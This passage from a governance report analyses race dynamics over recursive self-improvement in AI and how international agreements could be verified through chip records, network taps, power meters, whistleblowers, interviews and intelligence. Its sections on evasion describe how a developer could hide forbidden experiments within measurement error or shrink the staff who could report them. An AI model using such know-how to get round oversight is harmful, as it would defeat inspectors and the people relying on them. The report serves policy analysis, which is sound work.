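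The expected damage is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a disaster would cause each party a loss of 20, or five times the benefit, an expected damage of 3 means a 15% chance of disaster. The next table gives A's results for other chances.

| Chance that a project causes a disaster | Neither starts | Only A starts | Only B starts | Both start | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
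| 5% | 0 | +3 | −1 | +2 | Start |
| 15% | 0 | +1 | −3 | −2 | Start |
| 30% | 0 | −2 | −6 | −8 | Hold back |
| 30%, but a second project adds no danger | 0 | −2 | −6 | −2 | Do the same as B |

If the chance is 5%, both parties are better off if both start. If it is 30%, starting is a bad idea even for a party that cares only about itself. With these numbers, the parties face a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the chance is between 10% and 20%.

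The last row assumes instead that either every RSI project would end in disaster or none would, and that nobody knows which. A second project would then add no danger. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if one is already burning candles, the other may as well enjoy some too.

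Either outcome can last in this case, because neither party gains by changing course alone. Conitzer suggests that AI companies could drift into the bad outcome because they are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous AI and expect the same with RSI. The actual danger probably lies somewhere between the two assumptions.

### Trust, optimism and the prize

Whether A trusts B makes no difference in the first three rows, because A's best choice is the same whatever B does. In the flammable house, A's best choice depends on that trust, and A should hold back if it is at least two-thirds confident that B will. If the chance of disaster were 60% instead of 30%, one-third confidence would be enough, because A would lose more by starting when B would have held back.

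Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. If A had five rivals who decided independently, it would have to be about 92% confident in each of them to be two-thirds confident that none would start.

One optimist can also lead everyone to start. Suppose B thinks the chance of disaster is only 5%, while A thinks it is 30%. B will start regardless of what A does. If a second project adds no danger, A's best response is to start too, even though A thinks the race is a terrible mistake.

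A larger prize makes restraint harder. If the benefit doubled from 4 to 8, the 30% case in the third row would become a Prisoner's Dilemma. The benefit could double without any change in the technology, for example if investors decided that the winner would take most of the market.

Fear of coming second can have a similar effect. Conitzer assumes that a rival's RSI affects a party only through the shared danger. But a country might expect a rival with much better AI to dominate it. If being left behind meant an extra loss of 4, A would lose 10 by holding back while B went ahead, but only 8 by joining in. A would still prefer that neither started, but it would join in if B went ahead.

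These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining very different outcomes. Governments that fear different things may also struggle to agree on a limit.

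The model also treats RSI as a single yes-or-no decision, but in practice a company hands tasks over to AI one after another. Conitzer points out that people could make the decision more clear-cut by defining a red line, which would also give inspectors something definite to look for.

### What an agreement would have to add

In the 15% case, a party always gains 1 by starting, so an agreement would work if the expected penalty for cheating were more than 1. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 2, or half the benefit of RSI. If they caught one in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 10, or two and a half times the benefit.

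A government can impose such penalties on companies at home, as the American bills would. Punishing another country is much harder, especially one with nuclear weapons or control of important supplies. In the flammable house scenario, an agreement might work without penalties, because each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, and inspections could provide that trust.

According to Fortune (2026), a July 2026 letter about slowing AI development called for a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. It also called for countries to coordinate on building the tools to do this. Some experts have suggested an arrangement like nuclear arms control to address the fear that a pause would favour China.

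Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what inspectors would have to establish:

- that a country's declared models and their outputs really came from the work it declared;
- that those models, and the data and code behind them, follow the rules;
- that known data centres aren't also doing undeclared work;
- that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered across many places.

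Anyone trying to cheat would look for the weakest check. A determined government, for example, would build a hidden data centre rather than submit a false declaration if inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding the data centre but a 90% chance of spotting the declaration.

### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find methods that could work even against a government determined to hide what it was doing. They describe six largely independent layers of checking. The table gives the state of each layer in July 2025.

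| Layer | How it would work | How ready it was |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions were common, but a rival could still get round them. Insecure chips might need replacing. |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needed suitable devices and better methods of analysis |
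| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre did, then rerun parts of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the total | Needed sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could begin with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could begin with little preparation |
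| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Agencies already do this kind of work, but other countries can't easily check their evidence |

Several imperfect detection methods could be effective together. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all were independent, the three that rely on people would catch about 88% of violations, and all six would catch about 98%. But the methods that rely on people can fail together, because a small, loyal team might both keep quiet and lie successfully in interviews.

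Automation makes this problem worse. Baker and colleagues say that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A secret project that once needed 500 researchers might need only 20 if AI agents did most of the work, leaving far fewer people who could report it. As research became more automated, the methods that are ready now would become less useful, and governments would need the chip and sensor methods more.

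Inspections could also cause harm, because inspectors might steal a model or learn how to build a better one. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence partly to avoid speeding up other developers, and it would have even more reason to worry about inspectors from a rival country. Baker and colleagues therefore favour methods that show whether someone followed the rules without exposing the underlying code or data. Some of the proposed hardware could also block chips from running forbidden work, which would give whoever controlled it a lot of power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any block.

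### Why research is harder to see than training

The six layers are meant for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, such as training a frontier model. That training takes a large building, a lot of electricity and a supply of chips that other governments may be able to track. Satellite images could help find the building.

Automated research can leave less evidence. GovAI warns that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing. Better software doesn't require new hardware, so an inspector who counted chips might see no change while the company's progress sped up. Agents that design training methods may also run on the same chips and use the same model as agents that answer customers' questions, so an inspector couldn't easily distinguish them by measuring power use.

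A company could hide small experiments among larger jobs. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can measure its total computing to within 2%. The company could use 2,000 chips for forbidden experiments without inspectors detecting a discrepancy in the total. Network taps or records kept by the chips might reveal such work, but they are among the methods that needed the most development.

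The results are even easier to hide. A more efficient training method may be a short piece of code that an employee can memorize or carry out of the building. Such methods also shrink the training runs that inspectors look for, so over time more runs would fall below a threshold of "thousands" of chips.

One advantage of a high threshold is that a university running a translation model on a few chips wouldn't have to admit inspectors. But most people use literature tools that run in large data centres, where inspectors might examine what users type and what the model replies. Without good privacy protection, an agreement meant to control AI research could expose a chemist's unpublished results to a foreign government.

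Even perfect inspections would only show whether someone had broken the rules. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that choosing rules that reduce the danger is a separate problem. Someone would also have to act on violations. Nuclear inspectors report serious cases mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can both veto action, so a similar system for AI might be unable to punish either of them.

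### How long a lead would last

If only some developers accepted a limit, the others could catch up. GovAI cites a May 2026 estimate that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how long that would take. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law wouldn't bind their developers.

Suppose a law stopped the leading American companies while everyone else continued at the same pace. If the best open-weight model were still four months behind, it would catch up in about four months. If the law only halved the leaders' pace, catching up would take about eight months. California's proposed limit on the five fastest labs could have the same problem if the companies just behind them were free to continue.

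The real lead may be longer, because outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally. Developers that are catching up may also learn from the leaders' products and published methods, so they might slow down too if the leaders stopped.

A company that matches a rival model's test scores may still be unable to automate research on the same scale. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a million copies of it takes a huge number of chips. A limit could therefore keep working after rivals catch up on models, if governments could find and monitor the largest data centres. But if governments could only stop a few companies from releasing better models, the limit would delay progress by only a few months.

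### Appeals and promises

The existing binding rules are national laws, American state laws and the EU's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries but does not cap automated research. Governments have also published several international statements, none legally binding.

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deploying models. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

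The appeal doesn't mention RSI, which is one reason Brakel wanted more from governments. It does propose a body that could help with the trust problem in the flammable house analogy. But the appeal only calls for steps to "explore creating" this body, which is still far from sending inspectors into a data centre.

Nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November that goes further on internal use. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), frontier developers committed to having mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which Baker and colleagues consider one of the easiest methods to introduce.

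OpenAI and Anthropic signed Macron's Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. The declaration sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise and does not specify when a company must use its shutdown mechanism. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacks enforcement power.

Britain wants to reach a wider agreement, which it calls the Manchester Compact, when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two countries that matter most. However, getting all the members to agree may require weak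 wording.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but it has little proven technology to base them on. The institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

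The British timetable is later than some campaigners wanted. In Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), signatories asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026.

### The United States and China

On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing of AI". Trump also said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, but promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

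Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, took a different view. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, describes them heading to the UN to ask for oversight. Their companies could benefit from a rule that restrained everyone, though they might also prefer one they had helped write.

Trump's rejection of a global scheme didn't rule out a deal with China, whose president, Xi Jinping, he was due to meet a few days later. Such a deal would need trust between only two governments, but each would have to control its own companies and worry about developers elsewhere. Brookings (2026) described a widening divide between the United States and China at the summer's AI summits, including the first UN dialogue on governing AI, to which all 193 member states were invited.

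China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, but not models that a company uses only for its own research. A 2024 safety framework from a Chinese standards body lists the possibility that AI will try to seize control from humans, but the framework is guidance rather than law. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that Chinese and American lawmakers both seemed to be backing away from more ambitious rules, because neither government wanted to fall behind the other.

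Some prominent Chinese scientists want governments to do more. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in arguing that governments should be ready to halt the development of AI systems that show worrying abilities.

None of this commits China to an international limit, but its leaders' views matter. In Conitzer's model, two parties are much more likely to hold back if both think a disaster is likely than if one is optimistic. A deal is therefore more plausible if Chinese leaders share Yao's concerns, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they do.

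Rival governments could start with steps that require less trust. GovAI suggests sharing information about incidents, agreeing to report early signs of an intelligence explosion, and running war games to practise their responses. It also suggests that countries state whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding automated AI research. Stating this clearly could prevent misunderstandings, but a threat to attack a data centre could start a conflict.
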